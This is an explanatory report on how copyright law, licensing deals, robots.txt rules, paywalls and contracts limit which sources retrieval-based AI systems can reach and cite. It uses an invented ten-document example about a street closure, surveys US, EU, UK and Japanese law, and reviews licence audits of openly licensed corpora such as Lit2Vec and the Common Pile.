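# How licensing limits on source material shape which evidence AI systems can cite

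## How an AI system finds and cites sources, and where rights get in the way

A retrieval-based AI system searches a collection of documents (its corpus) or the web and bases its answer on what it finds. Examples include ChatGPT when it searches the web and an assistant that searches a law firm's own case files. Most of these systems include citations, which name or link to sources so that readers can check the answer's statements.

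An AI system can cite only the sources it is able and permitted to reach at a given time. This accessible pool leaves out much of what people have published, largely because of copyright, contracts, paywalls and blocks on automated visitors. These restrictions affect which evidence AI systems can cite, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

Published text falls into four groups, based on the terms on which a developer can obtain it. Anyone can copy, change and share openly licensed text, such as Wikipedia's, for any purpose. Free-to-read text costs nothing to open, but its owner has given no general permission to copy it or process it by machine. Some text is available through a licensing deal, in which a publisher lets an AI company use its content for training, answers or both. The rest is closed text in subscription journals, paywalled newspapers and commercial databases.

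A developer can include an openly licensed article in full in a corpus and give outsiders a copy of that corpus to inspect. An article that is only free to read can become unavailable at any time if its owner adds a block. People often confuse the two because both open in a browser without a login. Each label applies to a particular copy of a work, so a journal article may be closed while its preprint, the version the researchers posted before publication, is free to read.

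### One question and ten documents

Suppose someone asks whether closing Alder Street to cars hurt the shops there. Ten documents are relevant, and the last column shows what happens to each. The street and the documents are invented.

| | Document | Access | What it reports | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City council's six-month evaluation | Openly licensed | Footfall up 12%; no sales figures | Cited |
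| 2 | Wikipedia article on the scheme | Openly licensed | The council's footfall figure | Used, not cited |
| 3 | Cycling campaign's blog post | Free to read | "Shops are thriving", on the same footfall figure | Cited |
| 4 | Traders' association survey, a scanned bulletin | Free to read | 38 of 60 shops report lower sales | Lost in ranking |
| 5 | Local newspaper investigation | Free to read | Takings at 20 shops down 9% in year one | Lost in acquiring: robots.txt |
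| 6 | Preprint of a university study | Free to read | Card spending down 6% in year one | Lost in opening: active block |
| 7 | Journal version of that study | Closed | Down 6% in year one, fully recovered in year two | Lost in opening: paywall |
| 8 | National newspaper feature | Closed | Interviews with owners of four shops that shut | Lost in ranking: paywall |
| 9 | News agency report | Licensed by deal, for training only | Council and traders dispute the figures | Lost in indexing: deal terms |
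| 10 | Retail-data firm's report | Closed | Furniture shops lost most, cafés gained | Lost in acquiring: contract |

### Acquiring documents

Document 10, the retail firm's report, is the first source to be excluded. The developer could buy the report, but the firm's terms forbid customers from entering it into an AI system.

AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, which are programs that fetch them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts these crawlers by purpose. Training crawlers collect text for building models, search-index crawlers build the index behind an AI search engine, and user-request crawlers fetch a page when somebody asks a question. In the same order, OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

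Site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell these crawlers which pages they may fetch, but crawlers can ignore it. When Liu and colleagues monitored crawlers on their own sites, most large AI companies' crawlers complied and ByteDance's did not. Owners can also block crawlers actively by having the server return an error, require a CAPTCHA, or serve fake content. This blocking can keep a site out of an index even if its robots.txt permits everything. OpenAI advises site owners whose pages its crawlers cannot fetch to check robots.txt first and then any protection service, such as Cloudflare or Akamai.

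A site may refuse training and still allow search because search results can bring it visitors and training does not. Most sites exist to reach people, and many earn their money from advertising shown to those people, according to the technical post *AIPREF update*. OpenAI treats the two settings as independent, so a newspaper can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. The local paper in the example has also set an access ban, a robots.txt rule against the search-index or user-request crawler, so document 5 is unavailable. Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots* reports that 71% of 100 top news sites had at least one such ban.

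Google separates search from AI less clearly, because it fetches pages for both with the same crawlers. Its robots.txt entry for AI, Google-Extended, is a label with no crawler of its own. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, a site that disallows it refuses both the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app, which means supplying a model with retrieved text when a user asks a question. The entry has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, the generated answers inside Google Search. Google began testing a separate switch for those in June 2026, which it described in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

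On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a single robots.txt entry, drafted by the Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley, that lets a site refuse training by all four companies. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) points out that the draft has no official standing and offers no equivalent for search. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google the entry will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages. A publisher that wants only to refuse training may therefore disappear from those Gemini answers but still appear in another company's answers.

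Companies also differ on whether the crawlers that fetch pages at a user's request obey robots.txt. Anthropic says that its crawler does. OpenAI says that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person initiates the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* records that OpenAI dropped an earlier commitment to comply on 9 December 2025. Liu and colleagues had listed ChatGPT-User as compliant only weeks earlier, so the date of any table of compliant crawlers matters.

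### Indexing, ranking and opening the text

Eight documents remain. To index them, the developer stores some representation of each. Storing the full text makes a copy, which copyright law may or may not allow without permission. Document 9 drops out at this step because the AI company paid the news agency for the right to use its material in training, but not in answers.

Few outsiders have measured what a large commercial index holds. The best account so far is *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*, a Search Engine Land article by Olivier de Segonzac, co-founder of the search consultancy RESONEO. His team captured 1,200 ChatGPT answers in July 2026 by recording the data that ChatGPT sends to the browser. The article describes an index, run by OpenAI itself, that holds a title and a snippet of about 200 characters for each page. The snippet is the same whatever the user asks. The article also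 describes a cache of full pages from earlier visits. Some copies were more than 90 days old, so a page can stay in use for months after its owner has changed or withdrawn it. This is a good outside reconstruction, but OpenAI has confirmed none of it, de Segonzac's firm sells search advice, and the system changes every few weeks.

Site owners can also limit what an index holds. Search Engine Journal reports that, under Microsoft's guidelines, one page tag keeps a page out of Copilot's answers and another limits Copilot to the page's address, title and snippet. Rijo notes that sites relying on these tags will lose their Microsoft AI opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new robots.txt entry.

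The system then ranks the remaining seven candidates for the Alder Street question and keeps five. The traders' survey ranks too low because it is a poor scan titled "Members' Bulletin 14", a problem unrelated to rights. The national newspaper's feature also ranks too low, because the crawler could read only the headline and two sentences before the paywall, too little to match the question well.

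The set of candidate sources can depend on what the user pays. In August 2026 the RESONEO team ran the same prompts on free and paid ChatGPT accounts with the slower "thinking" modes switched on. Both accounts retrieved roughly 35 web addresses per conversation, but the free account drew about three quarters of its results from OpenAI's own index, while the paid account drew about three quarters from Google results that OpenAI buys from a scraping firm. A test on one tier is therefore weak evidence about another.

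The system tries to open the five remaining documents in full but loses documents 6 and 7. The journal's paywall limits it to an abstract, in which the study "examines card spending over two years" but no result is given. The preprint server let the search-index crawler in but blocks the user-request crawler with a CAPTCHA. Anthropic, for one, says that its crawlers do not try to bypass CAPTCHAs.

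Often the system does not try to open any pages. In ChatGPT's fast mode, 93% of the answers in the RESONEO sample were based only on titles and snippets. Across all modes in the sample, ChatGPT retrieved 61,332 addresses and opened 759. It cited 74% of the pages it opened and 7% of those it retrieved but never opened. This gap should not be read as the effect of opening, since the system presumably opens the pages that already look most useful. Still, a source that the system cannot open loses its best chance of being cited.

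### Writing the answer and attaching citations

Three documents remain, and the system writes that the closure did not hurt the shops, since footfall rose 12% and trade is thriving. It cites the council and the cycling campaign but not the Wikipedia article, which influenced its wording.

A careful writer with all ten documents would have reported that takings fell by 6 to 9% in the first year and spending returned to its old level in the second, with furniture shops losing and cafés gaining. The short answer is wrong about the first year and leaves out the traders. It also looks better supported than it is, because both citations rely on one footfall count. Nothing on the screen would alert the reader to these problems. An ordinary page of search results would at least have shown the headline of the paywalled newspaper article. An index built for AI answers serves a different purpose. Microsoft's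 engineers wrote that "grounding commits to an answer" in a post covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Bing On Search Indexing vs. Grounding Indexing* (2026).

The example is deliberately one-sided, since nearly every missing document reported trouble for the shops. If documents had gone missing at random, the answer would have had less evidence behind it but would not have been biased. If the missing documents had been the campaign's blog post and others that repeated the council's figure, the answer might have improved. Finding out whether real losses favor one side would require measurement.

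Citations are an imperfect measure of which sources an AI system can access. De Segonzac's team found that ChatGPT retrieved pages from the preprint server arXiv more than 2,600 times but cited them ten times, so a source that isn't cited may still be accessible. Some cited links also matched no search result, and de Segonzac suspects that the model produced them from memory. Querying OpenAI's models through the programming interface doesn't avoid the problem. Given identical prompts, the brands named in those answers overlapped less with the brands ChatGPT named than ChatGPT's own modes overlapped with one another.

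### Levendowski's argument, and what changes at question time

The worry that copyright tilts AI towards certain sources predates these products. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, Levendowski (2018) argued that copyright makes most modern writing harder to use. Large companies can pay for access, as Google did when it licensed articles from global news agencies after a copyright suit. Newcomers turn to material that is easy to get and legally safe, which she called "biased, low-friction data".

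Her standard example is the Enron emails, 1.6 million messages that a US regulator put online in 2003 while investigating the collapsed energy company. Developers trained on them for years because they were unlikely to be sued, though the staff of a Texas oil-and-gas firm with a culture of fraud don't represent people in general. Books out of copyright have a different slant, since most of those available when she wrote dated from before 1923. Wikipedia is a major openly licensed source, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, though a later estimate doubled that figure. Her remedy was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, which she thought should cover training.

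Levendowski conceded that copyrighted works are not neutral either. Fast Forward Labs' *Bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017) found her legal analysis persuasive but the benefits overstated, since recent textbooks might be no less biased than Wikipedia. The objection is fair, because wider access gives a developer more material to choose from but does not necessarily make the result better balanced.

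She was writing about training, but the problem changes when a system looks up text to answer a question. Leaving one newspaper out of a vast training set changes the model's behavior slightly, if at all. An answer about Alder Street rests on three documents, so losing one can reverse it. Restrictions on lookup also take effect sooner. OpenAI says its search results reflect a change in a site's robots.txt after about a day, whereas a refusal of training affects future models. Permission for one use need not include the other. A model trained on a newspaper's archive may be unable to look up this morning's edition. Conversely, the terms of Microsoft's grounding service allow temporary use of retrieved content for a single query but prohibit training on it.

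In Levendowski's account, developers choose easy data because they fear lawsuits. With retrieval, publishers also influence the selection by blocking crawlers, charging for access or signing deals, and the direction of any bias depends on which publishers do so. Levendowski comes close to this point in a footnote, where she expected paywalled papers such as *The New York Times* to struggle to match the impact of a free site such as Breitbart. She had human readers in mind, but the same paywalls apply to crawlers.

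Whether the missing sources matter depends on three things. The first is accuracy, or whether the system gets more answers wrong without them. The second is balance, or whether some viewpoints drop out more than others, as the traders' did. The third is whether outsiders can check the answer by opening the sources it cites and finding out what the system was unable to search. Improving one can make another worse. If the AI company bought access to the journal, the answer about Alder Street would become more accurate, but it would cite an article that most readers cannot open.

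## Working out what may be copied, indexed and quoted

A developer using the Alder Street newspaper investigation might copy it into an index, store it, pass its text to a model, summarize it, quote it and link to it. The law treats these six acts differently, and permission for one does not extend to the rest. Much of the law is unsettled. The main American lawsuits over AI answers have produced only preliminary rulings, and the first European case has produced an adviser's opinion but no judgment.

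### Facts and expression

Copyright protects the way a text says something, which lawyers call its expression, but not the facts it reports, however much someone spent to find them. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), which allowed one telephone-directory publisher to copy another's listings. An AI system may therefore report that takings at 20 shops on Alder Street fell by 9%, even if a newspaper spent months collecting the figures.

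A summary can still infringe if it follows the original too closely. Suppose a newspaper wrote: "By November Marta Bell was selling one sofa a week, and had taken to switching off half her lights at three." A summary that says her autumn sales collapsed only repeats a fact. Another summary might read: "Come late autumn, Bell sold just a single sofa every week and turned half the shop dark by mid-afternoon." Most of the words are new, but the details, their order and their effect are the reporter's. One such sentence is probably too little for a court to act on. But if a system retells the whole article this way, the reader gets the reporter's selection and structure along with the news, and has little reason to open the original.

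Copyright can cover even short, dry statements. Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court judgments, each a brief statement of a point of law. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, held that these headnotes are creative enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has force, but for now a developer can't assume that a journal's abstracts or a database's one-line summaries are free to copy just because they are short and factual.

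### The six acts in order

Copying an article into an index counts as reproduction under both American and EU law, even if no person reads the copy, so the developer needs a license or a legal exception. An open license usually permits the copying, on conditions such as crediting the author.

How a developer obtains text also matters, because the US and the EU separately forbid breaking through technical protection such as a paywall. In December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt does not violate the US ban. According to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. It is disputed whether a developer can avoid the problem by buying text that someone else scraped. Reddit has sued the AI search company Perplexity over this, and *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping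 Claims* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports Perplexity's reply that merely buying scraped data creates no liability.

Storage is harder to justify the longer it lasts and the more text it covers. EU law exempts temporary copies that form part of a technical process and have no economic value of their own, but a lasting full-text cache hardly qualifies. Some developers store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, but most systems also keep the text itself because the model needs it to write an answer.

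Passing the text to the model makes another copy, usually a temporary one. If the model runs on another company's servers, the developer also sends the text to a third party, which the subscription terms may forbid.

The risk in a summary depends on whether it reports facts or reproduces the source's expression. Quotation is riskier than many developers expect, since neither system sets a safe number of words. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Infopaq* (2009) that even an eleven-word extract can be protected if it reflects the author's own creative choices. EU rules allow quotation for purposes such as criticism or review and require a credit. Linking is the safest of the six, since a plain link copies nothing. The main exception is a link to a pirated copy, where EU law presumes that a commercial site knew the copy was pirated.

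### The United States: fair use

American judges decide fair use case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. Two older rulings are relevant to retrieval. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of whole books to make them searchable, because the results showed only snippets that could not replace a book. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the same court ruled against a service that let subscribers search recorded television news and watch clips of up to ten minutes. A retrieval-based system's index resembles Google's, but its answers resemble TVEyes's clips to the extent that they replace the source.

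The US Copyright Office made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training. It considered retrieval less likely to serve a new purpose when the system summarizes or abridges works such as news articles than when it provides links. The News/Media Alliance (2024), a publishers' trade group, had briefed the Office on retrieval a year earlier. Judges may find the Office's report persuasive but do not have to follow it.

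In the headnotes case, the Third Circuit also rejected fair use. Ross had used Westlaw's headnotes to train a rival search tool, which returned judicial opinions but not the headnotes. Copying can therefore fall outside fair use even when users never see the copied text. The ruling's reach is uncertain. The court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, and its rulings do not bind judges in New York, where most of the news publishers' suits are. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the court's reasoning to spread.

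*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* comes closest to testing AI summaries. A group of publishers sued the AI company Cohere over its Command models, which can search the web before answering. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the publishers allege that Command returns whole articles, long excerpts and "substitutive summaries" that replace the article. Cohere replied that its summaries put facts into new sentences. On 13 November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim. She relied on 75 examples, of which 50 were verbatim articles and 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase, according to *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

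That decision is limited because a judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The examples were also so extreme that they hardly show how a court would treat a summary that contains only facts. The publishers' own investigators produced them, and the same blog argues that they will carry less weight later if ordinary users never see such output. Cohere did not challenge the claims about crawling for retrieval, as the News/Media Alliance points out, so the judge did not decide whether that crawling was lawful.

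The suits against Perplexity have settled fewer legal questions. Dow Jones, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, sued in 2024. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss that case or move it to California, but Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she ruled only on where the case belonged, not on copyright. *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* sued in December 2025, and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss their direct infringement claims. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) quotes its argument that users cause any infringing output through their queries, without "any volitional conduct by Perplexity". Perplexity filed a new motion in April 2026 after the newspapers amended their complaints. MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026) reports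 that Perplexity also argued that the papers had identified no infringing output for nearly all of the works in dispute. In August it asked a judge to narrow a similar suit by CNN, still denying responsibility for automated answers.

A bigger ruling may come first in *The New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, where publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the fair use decision was still pending. The US government supports OpenAI on training, but a win on that issue would not settle retrieval, which shows readers the content of particular articles.

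### The European Union: mining, opt-outs and the press

The EU has no general fair use defense, but its 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts to generate information. Article 3 covers research organizations and cultural institutions doing scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Article 4 covers everyone, including companies, but only for works they can lawfully access and whose owners have not reserved the right to mine them. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable. Both articles permit copying for analysis, but neither permits showing the copied passages to the public.

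Article 15 gives press publishers established in the EU a right over online use of their publications, in addition to the copyright in each article. This right lasts about two years and exempts links, facts and "very short extracts". Scientific journals do not qualify, so only ordinary copyright applies to them.

*Like Company v. Google* tests both layers. Like Company runs a free, ad-funded Hungarian website about Lake Balaton. It sued over answers from Google's Gemini chatbot, including a summary of its article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. The Court of Justice heard the case in March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November.

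Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on the articles. He added that Article 4 generally permits training. In his view, retrieval is an online use that Article 15 can cover. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), sets out two tests. The first is whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. The second is whether the answer merely reports facts, or reuses the article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs to open the article.

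Google argued that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license their use in chatbot answers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Szpunar rejected this argument. Rijo also reports that Like Company's own example probably fails the test, because Gemini invented much of its summary, including a dolphin pool 25 meters long, and invented details don't copy anyone's expression.

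Under Szpunar's opinion, a provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent to its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that the opinion does not list such measures and suggests three of his own: instructing the model not to quote at length, limiting borrowed passages, and comparing each answer with its source. He also reports that Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out of mining, and possibly website terms too if current crawlers can read them reliably. The opinion does not bind the court, though the court often follows such advice. It has not set a date for its judgment.

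### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that builds a lasting full-text index there usually needs permission. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) record in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that the government backed away from changing this in March 2026 after protests.

Japan is more permissive about analysis. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows copying a work for purposes other than enjoying its expression, unless the copying unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Under 2024 guidance from Japan's culture agency, this exception does not cover retrieval when the system is meant to output the retrieved expression. Article 47-5 may still allow minor use in that case, such as a snippet that accompanies a search result.

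### What contracts take away

A contract can forbid what copyright allows. Commercial database subscriptions often let staff search and read but forbid bulk downloading or any use with an AI system, and these terms can cover facts that copyright does not protect. A customer who feeds the retail-data firm's Alder Street figures to an AI system may breach the contract without infringing copyright. The EU directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict the Article 3 research exception, and UK law does the same for non-commercial research. The directive does not extend this protection to companies that rely on Article 4.

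The enforceability of website terms is less predictable, partly because a crawler's operator may never have agreed to them. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that EU law did not stop Ryanair from using its website terms to restrict the reuse of flight data, even if no copyright or database right covered the data. American courts have been more skeptical. The lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying lyrics in breach of its terms, but Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim in 2022 because federal copyright law overrode it.

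Developers who buy search results face a third set of terms. These terms, like those of Microsoft's grounding service, may forbid building a permanent index from the results. They can also forbid keeping the text used to generate an answer, so nobody can later check what the model was given.

### The strongest arguments on each side

Publishers can argue that retrieval copies whole articles to sell a substitute for them. Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* points to Perplexity's slogan, "skip the links". Publishers also have experimental evidence of lost visits. In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited over 1,000 people and used a browser extension to remove Google's AI Overviews for a randomly chosen subset. When an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results leading to outside sites fell by 39.8%.

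Developers can answer that copyright doesn't protect publishers from readers who get the facts elsewhere. If somebody skips the newspaper because an answer reported the 9% fall, the newspaper has lost a visit but nobody has taken its expression. The experiment cannot separate these lost visits from visits lost to close copying, and the paper describing it states that the results do not settle whether any use is fair. This argument is the developers' best, and it works for short factual answers with links but fails when the system retells an article at length.

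Their other arguments are weaker. Perplexity says that the user makes the copy, but its own system chooses which articles to fetch and what to repeat. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026) argues that paraphrased summaries within "very short extracts" fall outside Article 15. Google funded the article, and Szpunar has since taken the view that paraphrase alone is no defense.

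Even if publishers win in court, a small site that depends on Google for its readers may be unable to refuse the company. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can.

### One article under two laws

This example uses document 5, the local newspaper's investigation, which is free to read but under an access ban. The developer has no license and no contract with the paper. The first column applies if everything happens in the United States, and the second applies if the paper and the AI service are both in an EU country.

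| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Copy into an index | Fair use is arguable but untested for AI answers; ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention in the one ruling on it | Article 4 probably does not apply, since the robots.txt rule reserves the right |
| Store the full text | Harder to defend than a brief copy | Needs permission, as the copy is not temporary |
| Pass the text to the model | Probably depends on what the answer does with it | Probably lawful under Szpunar's tests if access was lawful and the answer gives only facts |
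| Report the 9% fall | Allowed | Allowed |
| Retell the article closely | Probably infringes | Infringes under Szpunar's second test if it replaces the article |
| Quote one sentence | Probably fair use | Probably too short for Article 15; the author's copyright still requires a valid quotation |
| Link to the article | Allowed | Allowed |

The EU column doesn't settle whether fetching the article once for a user, without storing it, is lawful when the paper has opted out of mining. It might count as lawful access, because Szpunar's first test concerns effective technical measures and a robots.txt rule is only a request. A cautious developer would not rely on that before the court rules.

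A company that serves both markets with one index will probably follow the stricter rule and leave the article out. It can still report the 9% fall if another outlet that it is allowed to search has repeated the figure. The answer would be right, but it would cite that outlet instead of the newspaper that did the work. If the newspaper lifted its ban, Article 4 would allow the company to copy the article into the index, but would not cover retelling it. If the newspaper added a paywall instead, the company would need to buy access in both markets.

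## Taking stock of a corpus: licences, free text and transcripts

Of the ten Alder Street documents, only the council's evaluation and the Wikipedia article are openly licensed. A cautious developer could build a corpus from those two and avoid most of the legal questions above, but it would contain only one finding, the council's footfall count, and nothing about sales. A developer can find such gaps before users do by auditing the corpus, which means listing its documents, identifying the terms on each, and comparing the result with what a complete collection would hold.

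### How to run an audit

The list needs one row per document, with its publisher, date, type, length and origin. One row per dataset isn't enough, because a dataset's licence often covers only the compilation. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ODC-By, a licence on several large web corpora that does not extend to the individual documents, whose authors keep their copyright.

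The next step is to find each document's licence. Journal articles usually have a DOI, a permanent identifier that the auditor can look up in public databases. Web pages are harder to check. Some sites show their licence only as an image, which a text search misses, and others put "All rights reserved" next to an open licence. An open licence on a page may apply only to one photograph. Someone may also have reposted another person's work under an open licence they had no right to grant, a practice called licence laundering.

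Software that looks for license labels makes many mistakes. Kandpal's team searched billions of words of web text for labels showing a Creative Commons license, the most common kind of open license, and then checked by hand the 1,000 domains with the most text. The license covered all the text on only 537 of them.

When license records conflict, the auditor needs a rule. The builders of three large collections chose differently:

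- **Voting.** The chemistry corpus Lit2Vec, described below, requires two databases to agree.
- **Trusting institutions.** Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, accept the licenses stated by national libraries, universities and similar providers. They concede that some will be wrong.
- **Dropping doubtful sources.** Kandpal and colleagues left out OpenAlex, a catalog of scholarly works, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts, because they did not trust the license labels.

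The German collection includes material from both sources that Kandpal's team rejected, so a document can count as openly licensed in one corpus and not in another. Whatever rule a corpus uses, the auditor should check a random sample by hand. If none of 200 sampled documents has a wrong license, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

In the last step, the auditor compares the corpus, by type and year, with an outside list of what exists, such as a catalogue of a field's papers or the index of a newspaper's archive. The auditor also records why each missing document is absent, because the reason affects how to obtain it. A paper with no licence record may need only an email to its publisher, while a paywalled one needs a subscription.

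### Lit2Vec and the two-of-three rule

*Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of chemistry papers built for retrieval and text mining. The starting point was about 200 million records from the Semantic Scholar Open Research Corpus, of which 18.6 million were labeled as chemistry. The source had full text for 1.07 million of these, and 963,697 remained after text processing. Of those, 582,683 passed the license check, leaving 3.1% of the chemistry records. Missing full text removed about 17.5 million records, and the license check removed about 381,000.

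To check licenses, the team looked up each paper's DOI in Crossref, which holds the terms that publishers report; Unpaywall, which tracks free copies of articles; and OpenAlex, the catalog mentioned above. The team kept a paper if at least two of these databases listed the same acceptable license and the third did not contradict them.

The Lit2Vec corpus is 87.5% CC BY, a licence that allows any use with credit. Another 10.7% is CC BY-NC, which forbids commercial use, and most of the rest has similar terms. About 88% of the corpus is openly licensed in the strict sense, and a company would have to remove the other 12% or get permission to use it.

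The rule discards several kinds of paper that a developer might want:

- papers whose license appears in only one database, even if that record is right;
- papers on which the databases disagree, which can happen because a journal's version and a repository's copy have different licenses;
- papers without a DOI, which are probably more often old or from small publishers;
- papers whose license forbids adaptations, even if all three databases agree on it.

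About 108,000 of the full-text papers had no license record in any of the three databases. Even if the rule discarded all of them, at least 270,000 other papers had a record and still failed. A developer could probably recover some of these papers by checking journals instead of individual papers, since one check covers every article in a journal that publishes everything under CC BY.

The rule can also let in papers with the wrong license. Two matching records are good evidence only if they come from separate sources, but the same organization, OurResearch, produces both Unpaywall and OpenAlex. For about 71,000 of the papers kept (12.2%), only those two databases agreed. Requiring Crossref to be one of the matching databases would be safer but would exclude these papers. Amiri and colleagues report that every paper in the corpus passed license validation, but the validation applied the same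 rule used to select the papers, so it could not have caught these errors.

The Common Pile provides a rough check on Lit2Vec's count, because some of its papers come from the same upstream corpus. It has about 409,000 openly licensed chemistry papers from that source, compared with about 515,000 in Lit2Vec. Kandpal's team took license data from Semantic Scholar and kept only English papers, so the license rules explain at most part of the gap.

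### What the large open collections hold

The Common Pile, the German Commons and Common Corpus are three of the largest openly licensed collections, and all three exist to train language models. The Common Pile is mainly English, while Common Corpus is multilingual (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The table gives shares for two of the three, measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

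| Collection | Type of text | Share of tokens | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus (2.0 trillion tokens) | Out-of-copyright books and newspapers | 44.3% | Mostly 19th and early 20th century |
| | Government, legal and financial | 20.4% | Mixed, up to 2024 |
| | Computer code | 14.2% | Recent |
| | Scientific | 14.1% | Mostly recent |
| | Wikipedia, forums, video transcripts | 3.7% | Recent |
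| | Wikidata facts | 3.4% | Recent |
| German Commons (155 billion tokens) | Newspapers | 47.0% | Largest archive covers 1671–1994 |
| | Books and other cultural text | 35.3% | Mostly 18th to 20th century |
| | Wikipedia, forums, video transcripts | 12.9% | Recent |
| | Parliamentary and legal | 4.2% | Mixed |
| | Scientific and economic | 0.6% | Mixed |

By document type, nearly half of the German Commons is news, but almost all of that news comes from historical newspaper archives. The one current news source is Wikinews, a volunteer-written site that supplies 0.01% of the collection's tokens. The collection also has almost a million reader comments from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, but the paper's own journalism is not among the listed sources. Gienapp and colleagues acknowledge the bias toward old text and call adding contemporary German "paramount".

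Common Corpus has a similar gap. At least 370 billion of its tokens, or 19%, come from newspapers, but the largest set, from the United States, ends in 1963. None of its web sources is a news organization. Documents from the US patent office make up 10% of the corpus, nearly three times as much as Wikipedia, the forums and the video transcripts combined.

The Common Pile is newer. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of it, excluding case law and early 20th-century books, dates from 2020 or later. Patents are its second-largest source. Its journalism comes mainly from 20 openly licensed news sites, including Global Voices, the Russian exile outlet Meduza, fact-checkers in India and Zimbabwe, the Vatican's Agenzia Fides and Iran's Tasnim News Agency. No major American newspaper is among them. Outlets that depend on subscriptions or advertising have little reason to give their text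 away, so open news tends to come from outlets backed by a charity, church or state.

Licensing also limits which books a corpus can include. The Common Pile has more than 130,000 American books from before 1929, plus large sets from the Library of Congress and Project Gutenberg. Its recent books are mostly textbooks and open-access academic works. A system limited to this collection could cite a 1910 history of retailing or a current economics textbook, but hardly any recent popular histories or biographies.

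Kandpal's team found indirect evidence of other gaps by training identical small models on different collections. The model trained on the Common Pile did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but on some tests of everyday reasoning it did clearly worse than models trained on ordinary web text. The team suspects that the Common Pile lacks relevant text, and notes that it has little from personal blogs or about hobbies and sports.

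### What carries over from training to retrieval

These percentages matter less for retrieval than for training. Common Corpus's 200 billion tokens of patent documents affect a model trained on them unless the developer reduces their weight, but a search will rarely return a patent for a question about shops. Retrieval depends more on whether the corpus contains a suitable document. If it doesn't, the system may return an old one, such as a 1930s newspaper report on traffic and trade. Filtering by date and showing each source's date reduce that risk. Developers can also combine training and retrieval, as in the SILO experiments, where a model trained on openly licensed text could look up other material.

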